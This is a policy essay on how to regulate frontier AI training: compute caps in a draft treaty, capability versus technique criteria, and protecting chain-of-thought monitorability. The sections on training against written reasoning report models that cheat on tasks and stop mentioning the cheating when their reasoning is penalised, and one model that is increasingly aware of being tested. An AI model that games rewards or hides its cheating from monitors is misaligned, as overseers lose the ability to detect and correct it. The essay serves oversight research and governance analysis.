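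Lawmakers already use training compute thresholds, but to give developers extra duties rather than to cap training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the two best-known thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

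Laws in California and New York that took effect in 2026 also impose transparency and safety obligations on developers of frontier models, according to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026). None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size.

The MIRI cap is one-tenth of the European threshold and one-hundredth of the revoked American one. A developer could therefore break the treaty by training a model too small for the EU to presume systemic risk.

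Mistakes also do more harm under a ban. If a reporting threshold is too low, a company fills in forms for a harmless model, but if a cap is too low, nobody can build that model. A threshold that is too high does less damage in Europe than under the treaty, because the European Commission can designate a model as risky whatever its training compute. The treaty's technical body has a similar power only over runs in the monitored tier, and it gets no information about runs below 10^22 FLOP.

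### Reasoning models and compute as a measure

Caputo's main criticism is that compute thresholds are based on the assumption that developers improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining. In early 2025, several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs and were turning to reasoning models. These work through a problem in many written steps before answering, so part of their ability comes from compute used while people are using them. The European threshold refers to the "cumulative compute used" for training, and Caputo thinks covering reasoning would stretch that wording quite far.

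Pretraining has kept improving since then, as Magic's result shows, but it now takes less compute to get the same capability. This is as much of a problem for a threshold measured in FLOP as a stall would have been.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of the mismatch. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have worried more about the older one. Epoch AI treated this as an exception that GPT-6 would probably not repeat. However, its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

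The draft treaty counts post-training as training and gives older models a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP. But that limit applies to each run, so a company could plan several runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model. Inspectors would have to approve each run, so they could stop the series if they noticed it. Adding the word "cumulative" to the limit would be safer.

The time a model spends reasoning is harder to cap. Barnett replies that if dangerous results take a lot of compute for reasoning, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

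This reply doesn't work for models that can do AI research. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that these could bring superintelligence much closer. By the autumn of 2026, METR found that AI was already speeding up model development at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control the use of models as well as their training, and that controlling use is more invasive. Barnett explains that it is also much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A treaty signed now would probably need controls on the use of the strongest models from the first day.

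### Finding forbidden research

In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. In June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) listed 28 candidate mechanisms for verification. Eight concern covert projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Governments could start some quickly, such as interviews and whistleblower rewards, but most ways of checking what a chip is computing still need years of development.

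The most awkward evidence comes from Barnett's earlier study of the algorithmic innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. The draft allows undeclared clusters of that size, and the experiments would use only a tenth of the compute at which reporting begins.

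Eight H100s draw about as much power as eight American homes, so a satellite or an electricity meter would reveal nothing unusual. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. Governments would instead have to watch the people who can advance frontier AI, a fairly small group of perhaps tens of thousands. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. An American programme for reporting securities fraud pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

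Testing an idea at scale is easier to detect. Engineers report that many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team needs bigger tests to find out which are worth using. Those tests take hundreds or thousands of chips, which leave sales records and require heavy power lines and many technicians. Few clusters are that large, and most would already have inspectors. A covert team might develop a method on its own eight chips and then try to use it in a large declared data centre. Inspectors there would review the training code and treat an unfamiliar method as a sign of forbidden research.

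This check covers only monitored clusters, and a team whose method worked well enough on small hardware would not need to use one.

Criminal penalties would also discourage most people from attempting banned research. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, then at 10% the compute needed for a given capability would take ten years to fall threefold. A model that initially takes 10^25 FLOP would still take about 6 × 10^24 after five years, instead of 4 × 10^22 at the earlier pace. Even a research ban that some people broke could therefore keep the compute cap useful for a couple of decades. But the guess is speculative, and the people who continued might be unusually capable or have government backing.

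It also assumes people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing much of it by the time any treaty takes effect. A covert project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any scientists, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### Surveillance and academic freedom

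These measures are intrusive, as their proponents admit. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list tracking key researchers' locations and employers and monitoring their computers, and accept that such measures greatly expand government authority. Scher's catalogue adds auditors stationed inside companies, software that records employees' activity, and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

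Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse. They expect that a private company would then build superintelligence, and that between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research, and that narrow legal powers and openness would limit abuse. Barnett and colleagues argue that acting before dangerous models exist requires less surveillance than acting afterward.

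The last point is convincing, because people can run a finished model almost anywhere. The comparison with rule by a few executives persuades only those who already think superintelligence is near and would concentrate power in that way. The comparison also does nothing to protect scientists in a country that already persecutes its critics, where the treaty would give the government an internationally approved reason to watch computer scientists.

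The ban also raises a problem of academic freedom because it covers teaching and publishing. In the August 2025 talk, Scher acknowledged that an American ban on research by default would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is the 1946 law on nuclear weapon secrets. Scher described its constitutionality as still ambiguous after some 70 years, because the main case, about the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*, ended in a lower court without a binding ruling. The cryptography cases did not settle the matter either.

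Scher and colleagues also cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions voluntarily. But the biologists of 1975 stopped a few experiments and kept working on the rest of their field, whereas under the treaty, many AI researchers would have to give up their main subject for decades.

### Breadth and lost benefits

A method for training a medical model with half the data is application research, but it might work equally well for a general-purpose model. Under Article VIII, its status depends on whether it would "significantly increase" general capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. The researcher may not know this until the experiment is over. Scher recognises that it is hard to predict where research will lead, and suggests that researchers register their plans in advance and have them reviewed, perhaps automatically.

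Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their definition of AI may be too broad. They hope that the ban, though necessarily somewhat broad within AI, would do negligible damage outside it. That seems optimistic, since biologists, engineers and doctors increasingly depend on general-purpose models, and the ban on better chip designs would also make their computing more expensive.

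Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks these losses would make a long halt politically unsustainable. Most citizens would barely notice if their country gave up a nuclear weapons programme, but a halt in AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, and the people who would benefit from these can vote against it. Scher and colleagues answer that existing models would remain available and that specialised ones could still improve. They accept that their plan sacrifices some benefits, but think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Anyone who puts the risk far lower has good reason to agree with Koonin.

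### Enforcement between rival states

Koonin also argues that governments cannot verify limits on AI development. A nuclear programme needs enrichment plants that inspectors can find, whereas a training run looks like weather forecasting from the outside. Scher and colleagues reply that AI chips come from very few factories and that a data centre with 10,000 of them is hard to hide. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot tell what the chips inside are computing, which is why the draft puts inspectors in the building. Koonin's objection is stronger for small clusters, and MIRI's own researchers largely accept it there.

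Koonin also argues that countries keep agreements only when they give up little by doing so, and AI brings military as well as economic power. An open democracy would comply while a closed state could cheat, so the treaty might restrain only the more careful side. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would threaten whoever built it, so a government that understood the danger would gain nothing by cheating. They admit that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

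The draft's voting rules make cheating harder to punish. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Either country could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data the technical body collects and letting each reach its own conclusions.

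A country that concluded the other was cheating could then act alone. Article XII allows "protective actions" against anyone who is building superintelligence or about to start. Except in emergencies, a country must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

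Scher and colleagues regard force as a last resort and argue that spelling out the consequences makes deterrence more credible. They point to the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and either might break a promise not to retaliate if it were hit by an air strike.

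A country may also leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. One remedy they mention is to fit each side's data centres with switches that the other side could use to shut them down for good.

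## Capabilities or techniques as the test for frontier AI training

The company frameworks mostly let a training run go ahead and then test the model. They use a capability criterion, which triggers a rule when a model can do something dangerous or when somebody forecasts that it will. The draft treaty would stop a run because of its size or methods. This is a technique criterion, which triggers a rule because of how a developer builds or trains a model, regardless of what the model can do. The simplest technique criterion is a limit on training compute. Others could concern the training data, how a developer scores the model's answers, or how much of the design work AI does. Biologists face a similar choice between lists of agents and tests based on consequences, but AI methods change much faster than the list of known pathogens.

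### The best case for each criterion

The argument for a capability criterion is that the harm comes from what a model can do. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train, and a huge model that only forecasts the weather needs no special permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all take roughly this view in their frameworks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, also defines frontier AI by performance. A general-purpose model or system qualifies if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Because this standard is relative, no one has to update a numerical threshold as the field advances.

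Compute thresholds can miss strong models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give an example from September 2024. That month, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly trained with too little compute for the bill to cover it.

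The argument for a technique criterion is that people can't test for a danger they haven't thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, makes this case for compute. Every frontier developer needs compute, and officials can act on it early. The white paper would still use capability tests, but to adjust the compute threshold over time rather than as the main trigger for a pause. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a compute threshold can be used to require a risk assessment before training starts. It expected the burden to be small because only a few companies could train at the frontier, and only once or twice a year. There are still only a few such companies, but at least one, Anthropic, now trains models more often than that.

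Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike both kinds of trigger, also argue that capability criteria give companies a reason not to check whether their models are dangerous, because finding a danger would bring them under regulation. The public currently relies on these companies for most of what it knows about the dangers, so such criteria could leave everyone worse informed.

### How the criteria compare in practice

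| | Capability criterion | Technique criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | During training at the earliest, unless officials trust a forecast | Before training |
| Measurability | Test scores need interpretation | Fairly good for compute, poor for loosely defined methods |
| Unforeseen dangers | Missed if nobody designed a test for them | Covered if the model uses a listed technique, otherwise missed |
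| Evasion | A company can test too little or too weakly | A company can stay just under a limit or use an unlisted method |
| Cost to harmless work | Low, mainly the cost of testing | High for a ban, low for a duty to report |
| Going out of date | Models outgrow the tests | Developers find new methods or need less compute |

Both criteria are harder to measure than their supporters would like. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's tests of that model could not rule out that it was approaching several thresholds. The model was also much more aware of being tested than earlier models, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

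Somebody has to decide what counts as training compute, even though compute looks like a more objective test. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it used to generate training data, or count work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute its users consume might count as training. A regulator could settle each of these questions, but different states could settle them differently, and a company could arrange its compute accounting to stay under the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules rely on developers' own figures and that no government has an independent technical way to check them.

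Both criteria go out of date quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute measures a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Both models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in the limited test set.

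Suppose a test's hardest task is eight times as long as the longest task models can do today. Models would need three doublings in task length to reach it, which would take 24 months at the first rate and 14 months at the second. A test that models have outgrown can still show that a model is above a lower threshold, but not how far above.

A compute limit has a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that frontier training compute doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs would reach a limit set at four times the current largest run in about a year. After that, a ban would stop the largest runs, while a limit that only triggers extra duties would cover more and more ordinary models. More efficient methods also weaken a compute limit, as they would weaken the treaty's cap.

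A technique criterion is clearly better on timing, while a capability criterion usually burdens harmless work less. The two are closer on unforeseen dangers, because a technique rule helps only if the danger happens to come from a model that uses a listed technique. Compute is a sensible guess at what to list, since larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Listing a specific method requires a reason to think that the method itself causes trouble.

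### Training on written reasoning

Training a model on its own written reasoning is the technique with the clearest reason against it. Developers use other AI systems to read this reasoning, called a chain of thought, and flag signs of misconduct. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning is one of the main sources of evidence for judging both.

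*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about 40 researchers, many of them from the leading AI companies, gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is informative. On hard enough tasks, current models need the text as working memory, because they can't do a long series of steps internally. On easier tasks, they often write out their reasoning anyway. Models planning to cheat have sometimes written phrases such as "Let's hack". The text is still incomplete evidence, and a model may do some harmful things without much reasoning.

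A model's written reasoning is useful evidence largely because developers usually don't score it. In ordinary training for reasoning, the score depends on the final answer or action, so leaving a bad plan out of the reasoning doesn't raise the score. If the score also depends on the reasoning, training can raise it either by improving the model's behavior or by removing signs of bad behavior from the reasoning.

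Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 6 points on average and a cheating one earns 10. The developer then deducts 5 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating.

| Behaviour | Score before the penalty | Score after the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt | 6 | 6 |
| Cheating that the reasoning mentions | 10 | 5 |
| Cheating that the reasoning does not mention | 10 | 10 |

The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, but hidden cheating still scores highest. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it can remove the evidence of cheating without stopping the cheating. If the developer fixed the task so that cheating earned nothing, training would not reinforce it, and the model's reasoning would stay informative.

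Companies have therefore adopted a norm against this kind of training. thezvi quotes Google's policy of neither training directly against its monitors nor using their outputs as a training signal, and its appeal to the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to "look nice". It also favors designs that make a model write out long reasoning, at least until researchers have other ways to see what it is doing.

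The norm is a technique criterion, since it applies to weak and strong models alike. It works like a professional code, with no legal penalty. Its boundary is less clear than it looks, because training can affect a model's reasoning even when the developer doesn't score it. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may also make its reasoning more pleasant.

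### Accidental cases at Google and Anthropic

In October 2026 Google reported that one of its training runs had broken the norm by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts (earning points without properly doing the task) was also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used words connected with shortcuts 61% less often by the end of training, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

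Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If that means 26% more shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved when it was getting worse.

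In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring system, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. That is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. But this was a single small run outside any product, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not made clear whether it wanted to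 avoid doing so.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thinks Anthropic could have caught the largest error by inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring system received. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include no faulty example is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would find an error that affects 1 example in 10,000 only about 1% of the time. A developer could also check automatically by changing only the reasoning in an example and seeing whether the score changes. Redwood Research estimates that one person could have set up a reasonably reliable process in a couple of weeks.

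How much harm the errors did is less certain. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but not mainly through these errors. He thinks a more important cause is that the models don't clearly separate their reasoning from their answers, so training on the answers also affects the reasoning. Anthropic also did not rely much on readable reasoning in its argument that the models were safe.

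These cases are evidence about technique rules in general. The rule is easy to state and easy for a company to check internally, yet a company that wanted to follow it broke it repeatedly. An outside regulator would need access to the scoring code, or at least to samples of what the code receives, because the regulator could not prove from the finished model how the developer trained it.

### When training on reasoning may be justified

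Korbak and colleagues did not ask for an absolute ban. Process supervision, which scores the steps of a model's reasoning, might teach the model to reason more safely or let people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. They thought a developer might reasonably use it if it greatly improved the model's behaviour and made its reasoning only slightly less informative. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same exception. Korbak and colleagues also warned that a firm promise to preserve written reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

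There is now some evidence that one kind of training on reasoning can make it more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded a model when its reasoning helped to predict its output. The model answers the same prompt several times, each time with different reasoning, and the researchers calculate:

*reward* = [log *P*(output after its own reasoning) − log (average *P*(output) over all the sampled reasoning)] / length of the output

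Suppose one of four samples has an output with a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the top line of the formula is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict what the model was going to do. A second part of the method limits how much the output may change for a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

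They tried this on a small model that had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this in its reasoning. The table converts their percentages into counts per 1,000 programs.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that cheated | 863 | 266 |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 12 | 99 |
| Cheating that the monitor missed | 851 | 167 |
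| Programs that really worked | 112 | 486 |

The monitor flagged honest programs slightly more often than before, at 3.9% instead of 2.9%. The improvement is large, though the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. They think the danger is smaller with their method because the training never uses a monitor's verdict, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for.

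A complete ban on scoring written reasoning would forbid this repair along with the penalty that went wrong at Google. A better rule would forbid rewarding reasoning for looking innocent and allow other scoring after review. A developer that gets permission should keep at least one independent check out of training, so it can tell whether the model behaves better or only appears to.

The norm may also become less valuable over time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than the institute had expected. A rule that protects written reasoning achieves less if models need to write less of it. But until developers have an equally good replacement, this decline is a reason to protect the monitorability that remains.

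### One training run under both tests

An invented example shows how the two criteria would apply to the same project. A company trained a model, A, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to train a successor, B, with only 6 × 10^25 FLOP. B will use a new reasoning method that gives extra points for reaching a correct answer in fewer written steps. AI agents running on A proposed 80% of the design changes, and engineers approved them all.

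The capability rule bars the company from releasing or widely using a model that solves 60 or more of 100 hacking tasks. Model A solved 35. The technique rule requires approval before training if the run takes more than 10^26 FLOP, the developer scores the model's written reasoning, or AI does most of the design.

| Stage | Capability test | Technique test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | A forecast based on compute puts B below A, so training starts | The compute condition is not met, the reasoning condition is, and the design condition is disputed |
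| Day 45, halfway | B solves 38 tasks, which is under the limit | No new information unless the company changes its methods |
| Day 90, training complete | B solves 71 tasks, so the company can't release it | No new information |
| Later use | Finds only the abilities that somebody tests | Applies again only if the company trains B further |

The forecast was wrong because B's methods were more efficient. If each operation in B's training was worth five of A's, B had the equivalent of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 50% more than A. The compute condition failed for the same reason. A better forecaster would have tested the new methods on small models first, but gains on small models don't always carry over to large ones.

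The capability test did find the hacking ability, the one most likely to hurt someone. But it did so between day 45 and day 90, after B had acquired the ability, so a thief could already have stolen a dangerous model. The test also revealed nothing about B's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers read a model's reasoning to notice when it detects that it is being tested. If B's shorter reasoning leaves this out, its score on the next test will be harder to interpret.

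The technique test identified the reward for short reasoning before the company had spent anything on training. But the regulator could not have used it to predict that B would be good at hacking, and would have had to treat a harmless model trained the same way exactly as it treated B. The company could have gone ahead with B by dropping the reward, and B would have kept most of its hacking ability.

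The design condition is the hardest to apply because, as with Khanna's ban on self-improving AI, the company could say that its engineers were in charge. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related problem with compute thresholds. They ask whether a smaller model should be covered if it is built on a design that a covered model discovered, and what should happen when the smaller model discovers the next design. Always covering these smaller models may eventually extend the rule to nearly every model, but exempting them would miss the small models that AI-led research is most likely to produce. A waiting period on self-improvement would restrict A's help with B but would not determine whether B was safe.

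### Techniques that trigger earlier tests

A regulator could adopt a mixed rule, which would allow a listed technique but require earlier and more frequent tests when it is used. Whether training could continue would depend on the results. In the example, the company would have to run the hacking tasks and measure how informative B's reasoning was, both before training began and every ten days after that. It would probably find the jump in hacking ability weeks before day 90.

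Researchers already have a rough way to measure how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade the reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Anwar and colleagues used these grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, while they trained a model to write shorter reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200.

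If a rule required a pause once the score had fallen by 0.2, the developer would have had to stop somewhere between those two points. It could then go back to an earlier version of the model, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, or try to repair the damage. In this experiment, Anwar and colleagues recovered 56% of the average loss while keeping 80% of the saving in length. An average can hide a few very uninformative cases, so a rule should also cover the lowest scores.

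Outside inspectors would need more access than customers have. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing the full reasoning, because public attention might push companies to clean it up. Confidential access for inspectors would avoid most of that pressure.

The mixed rule makes mistakes less harmful. If officials list a harmless technique, developers have to run some unnecessary tests but can still do the work. If officials miss a dangerous one, the ordinary capability tests still apply, though later. The rule doesn't help with dangers that no test can detect, so a technique that might produce one would need a stricter rule. Someone also has to keep the list current, which American officials failed to do with their list of dangerous pathogens.

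### Rules that attach to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this problem by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. A covered company would have duties that apply to all its relevant work, and the legislature could decide how strict to make them. They compare this with finance, where products change constantly and regulators supervise the bank. Approving each product makes more sense for drugs, which change little once they are on the market.

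This works well for model B. The rules would cover the company before it planned the run, however little compute the run used and whoever designed it. The company would also gain nothing by not looking for dangerous abilities, since the rules would apply whatever it found. And the rules could cover risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a company might guard a valuable training method badly, or run hundreds of small models as a team that is more dangerous than any one of them.

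A spending limit is also simpler to check than a capability, and the biggest spenders change less often than the best models. But companies can move spending to partners or subsidiaries, so the law would have to count related companies' spending together.

The larger weakness is that the approach misses cheap projects. Magic's training run of September 2026 cost about $500,000, and a company far below the $1 billion line could use its method. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025, when frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Most of the strongest models still come from very large companies, so the approach would cover the main developers today. It will cover less of the risk if dangerous models keep getting cheaper.

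Also, a law that regulates the developer would still need a capability or technique criterion for when a particular training run should stop, though an official who already supervised the company could apply it with far more information.

Employees could also help by reporting violations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a breach of a company's own safety policy may not violate any law, so an employee who reports one may have no legal protection. It suggests that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports. Wider protection would be especially useful for training techniques, which leave little trace outside the company.

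### Biosecurity Data Levels

Controls on training data can reach small developers that a spending limit would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a model trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area even if it scores poorly on general tests. In biology, the main example, a fairly small model trained on data about viruses could be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a much larger chatbot.

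*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two sets of numbers don't correspond.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
| --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
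| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains |

The scheme mixes the two criteria, because it controls a training input, as a technique rule does, but sorts the data by the capability they could give a model. BDL-0 data would stay open to everyone. Researchers would run their programs on the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system, and only results that had passed a check could leave. The parameters of models trained on the most hazardous material would also have to stay there.

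Some evidence suggests that data make this much difference. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did noticeably worse on related tasks. When other researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, its predictions about such viruses improved. This suggests that withholding data can limit a capability, but gives little lasting protection if the model is published and anyone can obtain the data and add them later. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the most sensitive new data before they become generally available.

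The scheme still depends on forecasts, because data belong in a level if people can "reasonably" anticipate that a model will learn the relevant trait from them. The 2024 American policy on pathogen research uses a similar test. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and want experiments to show which data matter most. They assume that measurements of what a virus does are more revealing than its genetic sequence alone. Some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences. If larger models could do the same for more dangerous traits, the levels would need revision.

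The restrictions would probably hinder harmless research fairly little if the upper levels stay narrow. The proposal would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when rapid sharing can save lives. More than 100 researchers at the 2025 Asilomar meeting endorsed data controls in general, though not this particular scheme.

Data levels would be much harder to use against other dangers, such as hacking. A limited number of laboratories produce new measurements of a virus, and they can decide whether to publish them. But a model learns to hack from code and security manuals that are already all over the internet, and that programmers need to build and defend ordinary software.
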